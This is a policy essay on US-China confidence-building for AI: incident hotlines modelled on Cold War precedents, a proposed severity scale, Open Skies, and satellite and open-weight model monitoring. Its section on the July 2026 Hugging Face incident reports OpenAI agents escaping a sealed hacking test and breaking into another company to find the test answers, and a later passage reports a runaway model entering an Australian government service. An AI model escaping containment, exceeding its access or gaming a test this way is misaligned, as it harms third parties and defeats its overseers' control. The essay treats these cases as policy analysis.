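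Rivals tend to keep each other away from their cyber exercises, so states would probably be more willing to give notice of a model if they could leave out how it attacks. The notice could give the release date, say whether anyone will be able to download the model, and list the broad kinds of system at risk, such as web servers or industrial controllers. Two weeks' warning might be enough for defenders to install overdue updates. The receiving government would have to pass the notice on quickly to the people who run hospital networks and power grids. In 1995, notice of a Norwegian rocket launch did not reach Russian radar crews.

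## Warning each other about AI incidents

Rules about advance notice can cover planned exercises, but they don't help with accidents, such as when a drone loses its way or an AI agent (a model that acts on its own) breaks out of the network where its developers were testing it. For accidents, states need an incident channel, which is a standing line with named staff on both ends. They also need to agree on what makes an incident reportable, meaning serious enough that one side must tell the other.

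The channel would carry both urgent warnings and a shared record of past incidents. A warning has to arrive within hours, before the other government concludes that it is under attack, so the official who sends it will know very little about what happened. The record takes months to compile. It helps engineers prevent future accidents and shows whether a government will admit embarrassing facts. Officials are tempted to hold back the warning until they have enough facts for the record, and by then the other government may have decided that it is under attack.

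### How Washington and Moscow kept in touch

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline set up in 1963 was meant to remove that delay. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, so each side wrote in its own language, neither leader had to answer on the spot, and both had a written copy. Operators sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, to find faults before a crisis.

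The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship while Soviet warships were shadowing the fleet. Soviet commanders could see the planes on radar but could not tell why they had been sent. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the planes were going to investigate.

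Warships nearly collide too often for leaders to write to each other about every case. By American counts, the US and Soviet navies had more than 100 dangerous encounters a year in the late 1960s. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to stay well clear of ships they were watching. It banned aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other navy's ships, shining searchlights on a ship's bridge, and launching objects towards passing ships. Crews announced their manoeuvres with agreed signals, so they didn't need a common language. The negotiators set no minimum distance, because captains would have kept arguing about it.

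Each navy passed its complaints to the other through a naval attaché. Once a year senior officers met to review the cases with photographs and film, and kept the meetings out of the newspapers. By the early 1980s the American count of incidents had fallen to about 40 a year. Better political relations may explain some of the early drop, but the numbers stayed low after relations soured at the end of the 1970s, so the agreement was probably responsible for much of the decline. It could not stop deliberate collisions, such as the one in February 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail there.

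The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened that April, handle business too routine for leaders. Their staff exchange formatted text messages around the clock, including the missile launch notices. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Because the centres are used every day, their staff know the line works and don't take a message as a sign of panic. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, so a line for reporting one's own accidents can also be used to accuse the other side.

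### What changed after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. More than two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant over 1,000 kilometres away found radioactive dust on their shoes. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it, and Soviet officials said they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, adopted a convention on early notification. A state must tell its neighbours "forthwith", directly or through the agency, if an accident has released or may release radiation that could matter for safety in another country. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then the presumed cause, the weather, its own measurements and the protective steps it has taken, and it must promptly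 answer requests for more information. Each member names a contact point, and the agency's is open day and night. The duty covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

The convention has not ensured that states report accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where the Mayak reprocessing plant is located. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no government has ever reported a release. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone in western Europe, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify other states.

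In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a scale from 0 to 7 for the severity of nuclear events. Each step is roughly ten times worse than the one below. Officials use the scale to explain events to the public, not to decide whom to warn, and they often have to change their first rating. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on the day after the tsunami in March 2011, at 5 six days later and at 7 in April. If Japan had waited for the final rating before warning other states, the warning would have been a month late.

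The Soviet Union was much better at reporting on the Chernobyl accident afterward than at warning other countries about it. In August 1986 the chemist Valery Legasov led a delegation to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, where he spoke for about five hours and presented a report of several hundred pages. Many Western experts had expected evasions and were impressed by the detail and the delegation's willingness to take questions. The Soviet account put nearly all the blame on the operators, and an advisory group to the agency largely accepted it. In 1992 the group revised its findings and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power, a fault that Soviet specialists had seen at another plant in 1983.

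The report reassured foreigners even though it was wrong on an important point. They could check many of its details against their own measurements, and a government that admitted its operators had been reckless seemed unlikely to be hiding much else. But the report blamed the people Moscow was most willing to blame. A government reporting on a runaway AI model will face the same temptation to blame one careless engineer and leave out a flaw that its other models share. The remedy is to let other countries' experts ask questions and to reopen the findings later.

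### How people record AI incidents now

No comparable system exists for AI. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, both rely heavily on news stories. They are useful to researchers but miss most of what companies don't disclose. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting form so that incidents could be compared across countries.

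Some rules require companies to report incidents, but only to their own regulators. Under the European Union's code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, including the escape or theft of model weights. California's law allows fifteen days for most critical incidents and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Chinese rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four hours.

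A government cannot warn a rival about an AI incident until it learns of the incident itself. If a company takes the full five days to report an incident, even the best hotline cannot deliver the warning sooner. Any government that promises to warn within hours therefore has to require its own developers to notify it within an hour or so, even if the facts are uncertain.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

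On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced an agreement on a "bilateral communication channel", which the White House said was for "SI incidents" and China's State Council said was for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

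The two sentences are almost the same apart from the name of the technology, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent's later remarks are not entirely consistent. A week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. On 10 November he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according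 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which events would qualify, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. The nuclear convention and the European rules on unusual military activities both include a duty to reply, but none has been published for this channel. On the public evidence, the two governments have agreed to create the channel but have not yet built it.

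China and the US may also end up with two lines, one for AI incidents and one for military crises. China's foreign ministry said the governments would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A warning about a stray drone would presumably go through the military line, and one about a runaway commercial model through the AI line. A warning about an AI agent that broke into a military network could go through either, and officials in each country might assume that colleagues on the other line were handling it.

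Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism doesn't need strategic trust, because it rests on shared vulnerability. He wanted designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the two governments could easily set up such a channel but doubted that they would use it well.

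### Calls that nobody answered

Past incidents support Harjani's view. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government called it a mistake caused by an outdated map. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week, although the two governments had agreed on a leaders' hotline the year before. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to find an official who would speak to him. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers the same day. China refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right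 atmosphere.

The equipment worked each time. American officials tend to attribute the silence to the Chinese system, in which no officer may speak until the leadership has settled on a position. Chinese analysts have given another reason. They compare a hotline to a seat belt for a reckless driver, because it lets American ships and aircraft operate close to China with less fear of the consequences. Refusing a call also lets Beijing express anger without violence and with little harm to itself.

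China does keep up more routine contacts. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use as their model the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and of practical use to both sides. China suspended the maritime talks too, in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, but they resumed in 2024.

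An AI channel should therefore require as little as possible of the person who answers. A duty officer should be able to acknowledge a written message without asking permission, because "received at 02:20" commits nobody to anything. The line should carry routine traffic, such as a weekly test and notices of minor events. Leaders should not use it, since a call between presidents is a political act that either may want to withhold. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, adds that staff need technical expertise, which the existing leaders' hotline and defence telephone link do not guarantee.

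### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how long it can take to find out who is responsible. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public library of AI models, discovered intruders in its systems early in the week of 13 July. It stopped them and reported the attack, but did not know who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Staff had been testing the models' hacking ability in a sealed environment. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Lim and Kok describe a swarm of 700 agents.

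For about a week, Hugging Face knew that a capable attacker was inside its network but could not tell whether it was a criminal, a government or a machine. It tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish defence from attack. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download.

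This happened between two American companies, which could settle it between themselves. Stella Biderman, who runs the research group EleutherAI, told the Washington Post that people would have considered it "an act of cyberwarfare" had the model been Chinese. NonZero's newsletter essay *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a hypothetical escalation in which a group with no government backing uses an AI agent to black out part of the American power grid, commentators blame China on thin evidence, a president retaliates, and China strikes back.

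Two readers with influence in the field disagreed. Shashank Joshi of The Economist thought that Americans were unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks had generally been limited anyway. The other, unnamed in the essay, said that officials who could not tell whether China or a rogue AI was responsible would not jump to a conclusion. The essay's author replied that both were assuming a careful president with honest advisers. Joshi is right about the record so far, but it consists mostly of attacks by states trying not to provoke a war. A runaway agent has no such aim, and could attack a hospital or a military network simply because it seemed to hold the answers the agent was looking for.

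If a Chinese laboratory had been running the test, Washington would have learned the truth only after the laboratory noticed the escape and told Beijing, and Beijing decided to pass it on. A Chinese company would have had good reason to keep quiet, because an admission could easily have become evidence in the next sanctions case. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of copying American models on a large scale, and on 20 November, in an interview about the safeguards agreed in Shenzhen, Bessent also warned of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

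In June 2026, a runaway OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia and the United States are allies, so nobody suspected an attack. Tsinghua CISS, the research centre where Sun works, warns that major powers that deeply distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

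### Which incidents to report

The American proposal would cover incidents that could threaten national security. That definition is too loose, because each government decides what threatens it. Brown notes that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government. By that standard, an American chatbot that criticised the Communist Party to Chinese users would be a reportable incident, and Washington would not agree to that.

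A narrower definition could have two conditions. First, an AI system has done something that neither its developer nor its operator authorised, or someone has stolen a model with dangerous abilities. Second, the event has affected computers, people or forces in the other country, could soon do so, or could look like an attack to that country. The Australian case would qualify if the two countries were parties. The Hugging Face case would qualify while the agents were loose, since nothing confined them to American networks. A chatbot's opinions would not qualify, nor would a spy agency's deliberate hacking, which no government will report.

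Staff use severity levels to decide how fast to respond. A study by Brookings, an American think tank, suggests that governments hoping to prevent AI-driven military crises first need an agreed way to rank them, commonly by risk. Once an incident is under way, the most important factors are how far it could still spread and how much it resembles an attack.

| Level | What has happened | Example | First message | Answer due |
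|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of control inside the developer's own systems | A test agent copies itself to another machine in the same laboratory | None; enter it in the yearly record | None |
| 2 | The system reached outsiders and has stopped; no vital service affected | An agent entered a foreign statistics website last month | Within 3 days | 7 days |
| 3 | The system is still active and could reach the other country, or thieves have a dangerous model | Agents are loose on the internet | Within 2 hours of discovery | 12 hours |
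| 4 | It has hit the other country's vital services, armed forces or warning systems | An agent has shut down a power station or a radar | At once, with a message to leaders | 1 hour |

These suggested times are based on how soon the receiving government might act. Officials usually take days to respond to a cyberattack, so an explanation within hours will reach them in time, but they may have only minutes to respond to a blinded radar. The first rating should be provisional, as it was for Fukushima, and the rules should say that raising it later is not an admission of bad faith. Staff should pick the higher level when in doubt.

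### The first message and the first day

The first message can be short. It might read: "An AI agent from a company in our country has probably been entering computers in yours since about 18:00 yesterday. The company did not intend this. We do not know how many systems it has reached. It has used the nine internet addresses below. We are shutting it down and will write again in four hours. Please tell us if you see it elsewhere."

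The sender gives the addresses because the receiver can check them against its own records. The receiver can check an announced cut-off time by watching whether the traffic stops when promised. The sender can also run its logs through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and send only the string. Any later change to the logs would produce a different string. When the receiver's experts eventually see the logs, they can confirm that nobody has edited them since the string was sent, but not that they were complete to begin with.

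A warning should leave out some details. If the agent got in through an unrepaired software flaw, describing the flaw would give the rival a way into other computers, including the sender's. A rival can learn something about what the model can do even from a bare warning. OpenAI's announcement in July revealed that an unreleased model could help escape a sealed test and break into a well-defended company. The receiver's reply, if detailed, would show which networks it monitors and how closely.

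Suppose that an agent under test at an American company has reached the computers of a Chinese port operator. (The case is invented, and it would work the same way in reverse.)

| Hour | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company monitors show the agent using accounts outside the test. Staff shut down the test and find connections to China. | The port operator noticed intruders last night and has told the authorities. |
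| 1 | The company calls the government's duty office. | Investigators suspect a foreign intelligence service. |
| 2 | The duty officer sends the first message, at level 3. | The duty officer acknowledges it within minutes, without comment. |
| 4 | The duty office asks the intelligence agencies whether they have anything running in the same network. | Technicians find all nine addresses in the port's logs, and a tenth that the message did not list. |
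| 6 | The second message says the company will close the agent's remaining accounts at hour 8. | Officials ask about the tenth address and hold off from any public accusation. |
| 8 | The company closes the accounts. | Traffic from nine addresses stops. The tenth stays active. |
| 12 | The company finds that the agent rented a server in Singapore and copied itself there. The government asks Singapore to shut it down. | The last connection ends an hour later. |
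| 24 | The government sends a summary, the hash of the logs and a date for a written report. | The government says which questions remain open. |

The question to the intelligence agencies at hour 4 matters because American spies might be in the same port's network. If they were, an assurance that no American agency was involved would be false, and a Chinese investigator who found them would stop believing the rest of the message. The first message therefore makes claims only about the company. The duty office can say more once the agencies answer, but if their spies were in the network, it should say nothing about other agencies.

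The sequence also depends on the company noticing at hour 0, but in July the victim noticed first. The channel therefore needs a second kind of message, for a government that has found intruders to ask whether they belong to the other side. The other government could have 12 hours to answer yes, no or still checking. It could falsely answer no, but it would be putting a lie in writing without knowing what the asking government's investigators will find.

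After the first day, the two sides would start compiling a record of the incident. Within 30 days the sender could give a written account of what the agent did, how long it went unnoticed, in general terms how it got out, and what the developer has changed. The receiver would then have a month to ask questions. Specialists from both sides could review the year's cases at one private meeting, as the admirals did, and revise old findings when new evidence turns up.

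### Incidents between autonomous weapons

If two armed drones can fire on each other within a second, no message can arrive in time. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, adapted from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, to make machines less likely to accidentally escalate a confrontation and to reduce doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did.

The naval rules relied on captains who could see each other's signals and who answered to their admirals. An agreement on autonomous incidents would have to build most of that into the vehicle's software before it leaves port. The parties could agree how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, how it signals a turn, and whether it may ever fire first. They would also need to settle what it does after losing contact with its operators.

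States also treat uncrewed vehicles more roughly than crewed ones. In December 2016 a Chinese navy boat picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while its mother ship was nearby, and China returned it five days later. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. One of them struck its propeller, and the drone's operators brought it down in the water. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The Russian pilots would probably have been more careful around a crewed aircraft, so an agreement should apply the same distance rules whether or not anyone is on board.

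After an incident, the state that owned the vehicle would use the channel to say whether it was recalling others of the same type and whether the vehicle had malfunctioned. Recall matters because the same software fault may be in every vehicle of a fleet, whereas a reckless captain commands only one ship. The state could report what the vehicle did and that the fleet had been recalled without revealing the cause, which an enemy could exploit.

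### Silence, false alarms and false excuses

The most common failure is likely to be that a state gives no warning at all. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The two armies have had a hotline for decades, but Pakistan complained that India did not use it. Pakistani officers had to decide for themselves what the missile was. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day, and the day after that India admitted the launch and blamed a technical malfunction. India later dismissed three officers over the launch.

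An AI developer may stay silent for more ordinary reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or a lower share price, or the hope that nobody will notice. One remedy comes from American aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme have generally escaped penalties for them since the 1970s. States could similarly promise not to use anything in an incident message as grounds for sanctions or export controls. A government under pressure from its legislature might break that promise, and the other side would then stop sending messages.

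Governments can also send too many false alarms. Suppose an attack misread as deliberate would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. A government weighing one event in isolation should then send a warning whenever it thinks the chance of a real incident is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it followed that rule all year, it might send dozens of false alarms for every true warning, and the duty officers receiving them would stop waking their superiors. Including a rough probability in each message and drafting retractions in advance would help. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii sent a false warning of an incoming missile to people's phones and took 38 minutes to send a correction.

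A government could also attack on purpose and blame a runaway model. The timing of the message gives the receiver some protection, because an attacker would hardly ever reveal its own operation before the victim noticed it. A fast warning is therefore more believable as well as more useful. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that without any message the victim would think there was a 40% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If the explanation comes only after the victim has complained in public, honest governments might send one 90% of the time and attackers 60%, so the message lowers the estimate only to about 31%. If the warning comes before the victim has noticed anything, honest governments might manage to send one 50% of the time and attackers 2%, so the estimate falls to about 3%.

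Governments can also make it less useful to falsely claim an accident by holding a state responsible for damage whether or not it was intended. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada did not have to prove bad intentions, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, half of what Canada had asked for. If a state had to pay for its AI accidents and hand over logs each time, it would gain less by passing off deliberate acts as accidents.

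The yearly record can expose a government that repeatedly passes off attacks as accidents. If genuine runaway agents end up in defence or energy networks one time in ten, the chance of three in a row doing so is one in a thousand. The real chance could be higher, because victims notice intrusions in defence networks more often than in ordinary businesses, and one flaw in a model could send it to the same kind of target each time. Even so, three such accidents from one country would justify hard questions at the next meeting.

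## Watching from outside: Open Skies flights and data centres

A government that doubts a rival's declarations can check them with spies and satellites, without the rival's consent. From 2002, the United States, Russia and some thirty other countries also checked on one another by agreement, flying camera planes over each other's territory under the Open Skies Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Something similar may be possible for AI, because large data centres are easy to see from above and anyone can download many of China's best models.

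### Eisenhower's offer

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to give the Soviet Union a complete plan of America's military bases and to let Soviet planes photograph them, if the Soviets would do the same. This would have made it harder for either country to prepare a surprise attack without the other noticing. Khrushchev told him the proposal was a way to spy on the Soviet Union.

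He had a point, because Soviet officials already knew where most of America's important bases were, and the Americans knew much less about Soviet ones. Equal flights would have given Washington far more new information. Eisenhower had also approved the U-2 spy plane eight months before making the offer. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union without permission from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in 1960.

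President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Ottawa the next February. Soviet negotiators wanted to close some areas to the flights and make visitors use the host's planes. They eventually gave up the closed areas but won the right to supply the plane. The members signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki in March 1992, and it entered into force in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

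### One flight, step by step

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Global Affairs Canada, 2002) set rules for almost every hour of a US observation visit to Russia while both countries were members.

The United States first needed an available flight under the quotas. Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, and 2 for Portugal. A member could fly no more missions than it had to accept, and no country could use more than half of another's quota. The first allocation gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia and Belarus received four over the United States and 22 over Canada and NATO's European members.

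At least 72 hours before landing, the United States told Russia and every other member when its team would arrive, in which aircraft, who was coming (with passport numbers) and roughly how far it wanted to fly. It did not yet reveal the route, but the Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that three days still gave the host time to suspend sensitive exercises or activities.

When the plane landed, Russian officials checked that covers were over the camera openings. Only someone outside the plane could remove them, so the crew could not take pictures on the way in. The Russians then inspected the aircraft and its sensors. They also had to provide a ground target for the plane to photograph, to show that its cameras performed as declared.

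The Americans then submitted a route, which could pass over any point in Russia, including military areas closed to other aircraft. Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but could not use changes to prevent the Americans from observing a place. If the two sides still disagreed after eight hours, the Americans could leave without the flight counting against their quota. Otherwise they took off at least 24 hours after submitting the route. They could not circle over one spot or cross their own path, and flights from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, could cover up to 5,000 kilometres.

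Two Russian monitors and an interpreter flew with the crew, plus one more monitor for each sensor station the crew operated. Cameras could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Every sensor had to be a type that any member could buy, and the plane could not carry equipment that recorded radio signals.

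The flight had to end within 96 hours of the crew's arrival. The film stayed on board until the flight ended. Both sides watched the crew seal it, and officials from both could watch technicians develop it. Russia received a copy, and any other member could order one. The two sides signed a report, which the Americans sent to all members within a week.

Russia could instead insist that the visitors use a Russian plane, an arrangement known as the taxi option. This removed Russia's worry about hidden sensors, but the visitors then had to worry about poor cameras. The host therefore had to install the full set of sensors at the best quality the treaty allowed, and the visitors inspected them. Spitzer (2019) noted in *Cooperative transparency* that states regularly photographed unfriendly neighbours from the air using facilities those neighbours provided.

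### Why the Americans took part

American spy satellites could take far more detailed images than the treaty's cameras. By the treaty's last years, even commercial satellites offered sharper images, with a resolution of 25 centimetres compared with the treaty's limit of 30, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Most of America's allies had no reconnaissance satellites, and Open Skies flights gave them pictures of their own. A British mission cost about £50,000. Russia had little reason to open its territory to Poland or Norway alone, but it wanted to fly over the United States and American bases in Europe, so American membership helped to keep Russian territory open to the other members.

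The pictures were also unclassified, so an American official could show them to Ukraine or a newspaper without revealing what a spy satellite can do. Flights could also show political support. After Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in November 2018, the United States flew an extra mission over Ukraine with allied observers aboard. The United States used the treaty heavily, flying nearly three times as many missions over Russia as Russia flew over it.

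### How it broke down

In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Russian officials said a Polish crew had flown back and forth there and disrupted civil aviation. They also argued that 500 kilometres was generous for such a small place. Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometres, or about 30 for each kilometre of a 500-kilometre flight, compared with about 2,600 for each kilometre of the longest permitted flight over Russia as a whole. American officials replied that the treaty contained no such limit and that Russia kept missiles in Kaliningrad that threatened NATO countries.

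The second dispute was about Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia recognised as independent states after its war with Georgia in 2008. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border of any state outside it, so Russia refused to let planes fly that close to the two regions. Accepting this refusal would have meant recognising them as states. Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights in 2012. The members' commission met every month in Vienna (The Moscow Times, 2020), but it decided by consensus, and in 2018 the dispute prevented regular flights altogether.

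In September 2019 Russia kept an American and Canadian crew away from a large military exercise, citing safety. Under the Open Skies Treaty, it should have suspended the dangerous activity or offered another height, route or time. The United States had already responded to Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad by shortening Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stops at two air bases.

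The American complaint most relevant to spying was about flights that the treaty allowed. In 2016 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency told Congress that Russia could learn a great deal about American infrastructure, bases and ports from the flights, especially with new digital cameras and image-processing software. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal in May 2020, he said that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to plan strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Russia denied misusing the treaty. The treaty allowed members to use the data "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty", but neither country could check how the other's analysts used the photographs.

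The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States. It did not get the guarantees it wanted, announced in January 2021 that it would leave, and had left by the end of that year. The treaty's 32 remaining members can still fly over one another but no longer over Russia, the country most of them worry about.

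### Which of the rules held

The limits on cameras and the presence of host officials held up well. States argued over where planes could fly and what happened to the pictures afterwards, and rarely over smuggled equipment. Even the dispute over Russia's new digital cameras went through the treaty's procedure for certifying sensors, and the United States approved the cameras in 2018 after first refusing. But limiting resolution does not limit what software can extract from a thousand pictures taken over several years.

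Equal quotas probably make an agreement easier to defend at home, but they do not ensure that both sides gain equally. In 1955 the Soviets thought equal access would favour the Americans, and by 2016 some American officers thought it favoured the Russians. Each side focused on what it was giving away.

The Open Skies Treaty let visitors photograph anything, for any reason connected with openness about military forces, so anyone could make Pompeo's charge at any time. Had the members agreed to look only for troop concentrations, a Russian crew would have had to explain why it was photographing a port with no ships in it. But that limit would have given up a major benefit, because the right to look anywhere made it hard to hide an army.

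Sharing the results with every member worked as long as everyone stayed in the treaty. It reassured the host, which knew exactly what the visitors had seen, and it attracted small countries that could afford few flights. Once the United States had left, though, the rule meant that American officials might still see pictures of Russia through their allies, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

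### What anyone can see of a data centre

Photographing a data centre does not require a treaty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds sites through news reports, building permits and satellite pictures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers can use.

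Researchers count the fans and measure their width to work out how much heat each cooling unit can remove. They multiply that by the number of units, then subtract a share for lighting and other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but a first attempt at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin produced an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling for another.

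*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to a site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, had built nearly identical three-storey buildings there in three zones. The buildings in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so they probably held ordinary servers. Four buildings elsewhere on the site had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing.

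The researchers also checked whether the buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move between the moments at which a satellite records each colour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, also cites cars parked in front of one building as a clue. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were working.

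To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 chips of one model and 8,000 of an older one, with a combined computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, an American chip that analysts use as a unit of measure. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which has about 14 times the capacity of their central estimate. This offers some reassurance to an American official who fears a secret Chinese sprint in AI, and it requires no help from China.

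National totals are much less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differed fifteenfold. Its own count, which covers data centres of every kind, was more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes about 46% of the world's AI computing, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings with no obvious cooling equipment outside can hold tens of thousands of chips.

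Chinese analysts can also watch American sites from outside, and their work is easier because local governments in the United States often put permits online. In June 2026 a Chinese satellite company under American sanctions published pictures of the headquarters of Nvidia and Apple. The company called them "routine satellite news" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*). That is a fair description of pictures of office buildings, but an American security official might reasonably wonder why a sanctioned company chose those two.

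### Testing a rival's models without asking

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a foreign government can download one and run it on its own computers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done this repeatedly since 2025. CAISI presented the results of its first DeepSeek evaluation partly as a reason to buy American, which was an unpromising start for confidence-building.

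Later tests were more careful. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine sets of problems in five fields, including hacking, software and mathematics. The testers ran the model on rented American chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check their setup, they first reproduced one of the company's published scores, much as an Open Skies crew photographed a target on the ground. They had fixed the overall list of tests beforehand, so they could not pick the ones that made the model look bad.

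Going by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 seemed about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. The estimates differed mostly because CAISI's tests included problems that DeepSeek had not reported on, some of which had never been public. On one private test of translating programs between computer languages, V4 scored 44% and the best American model 78%, while on a well-known set of science questions they scored 90% and 96%. Public questions may have been in a model's training data.

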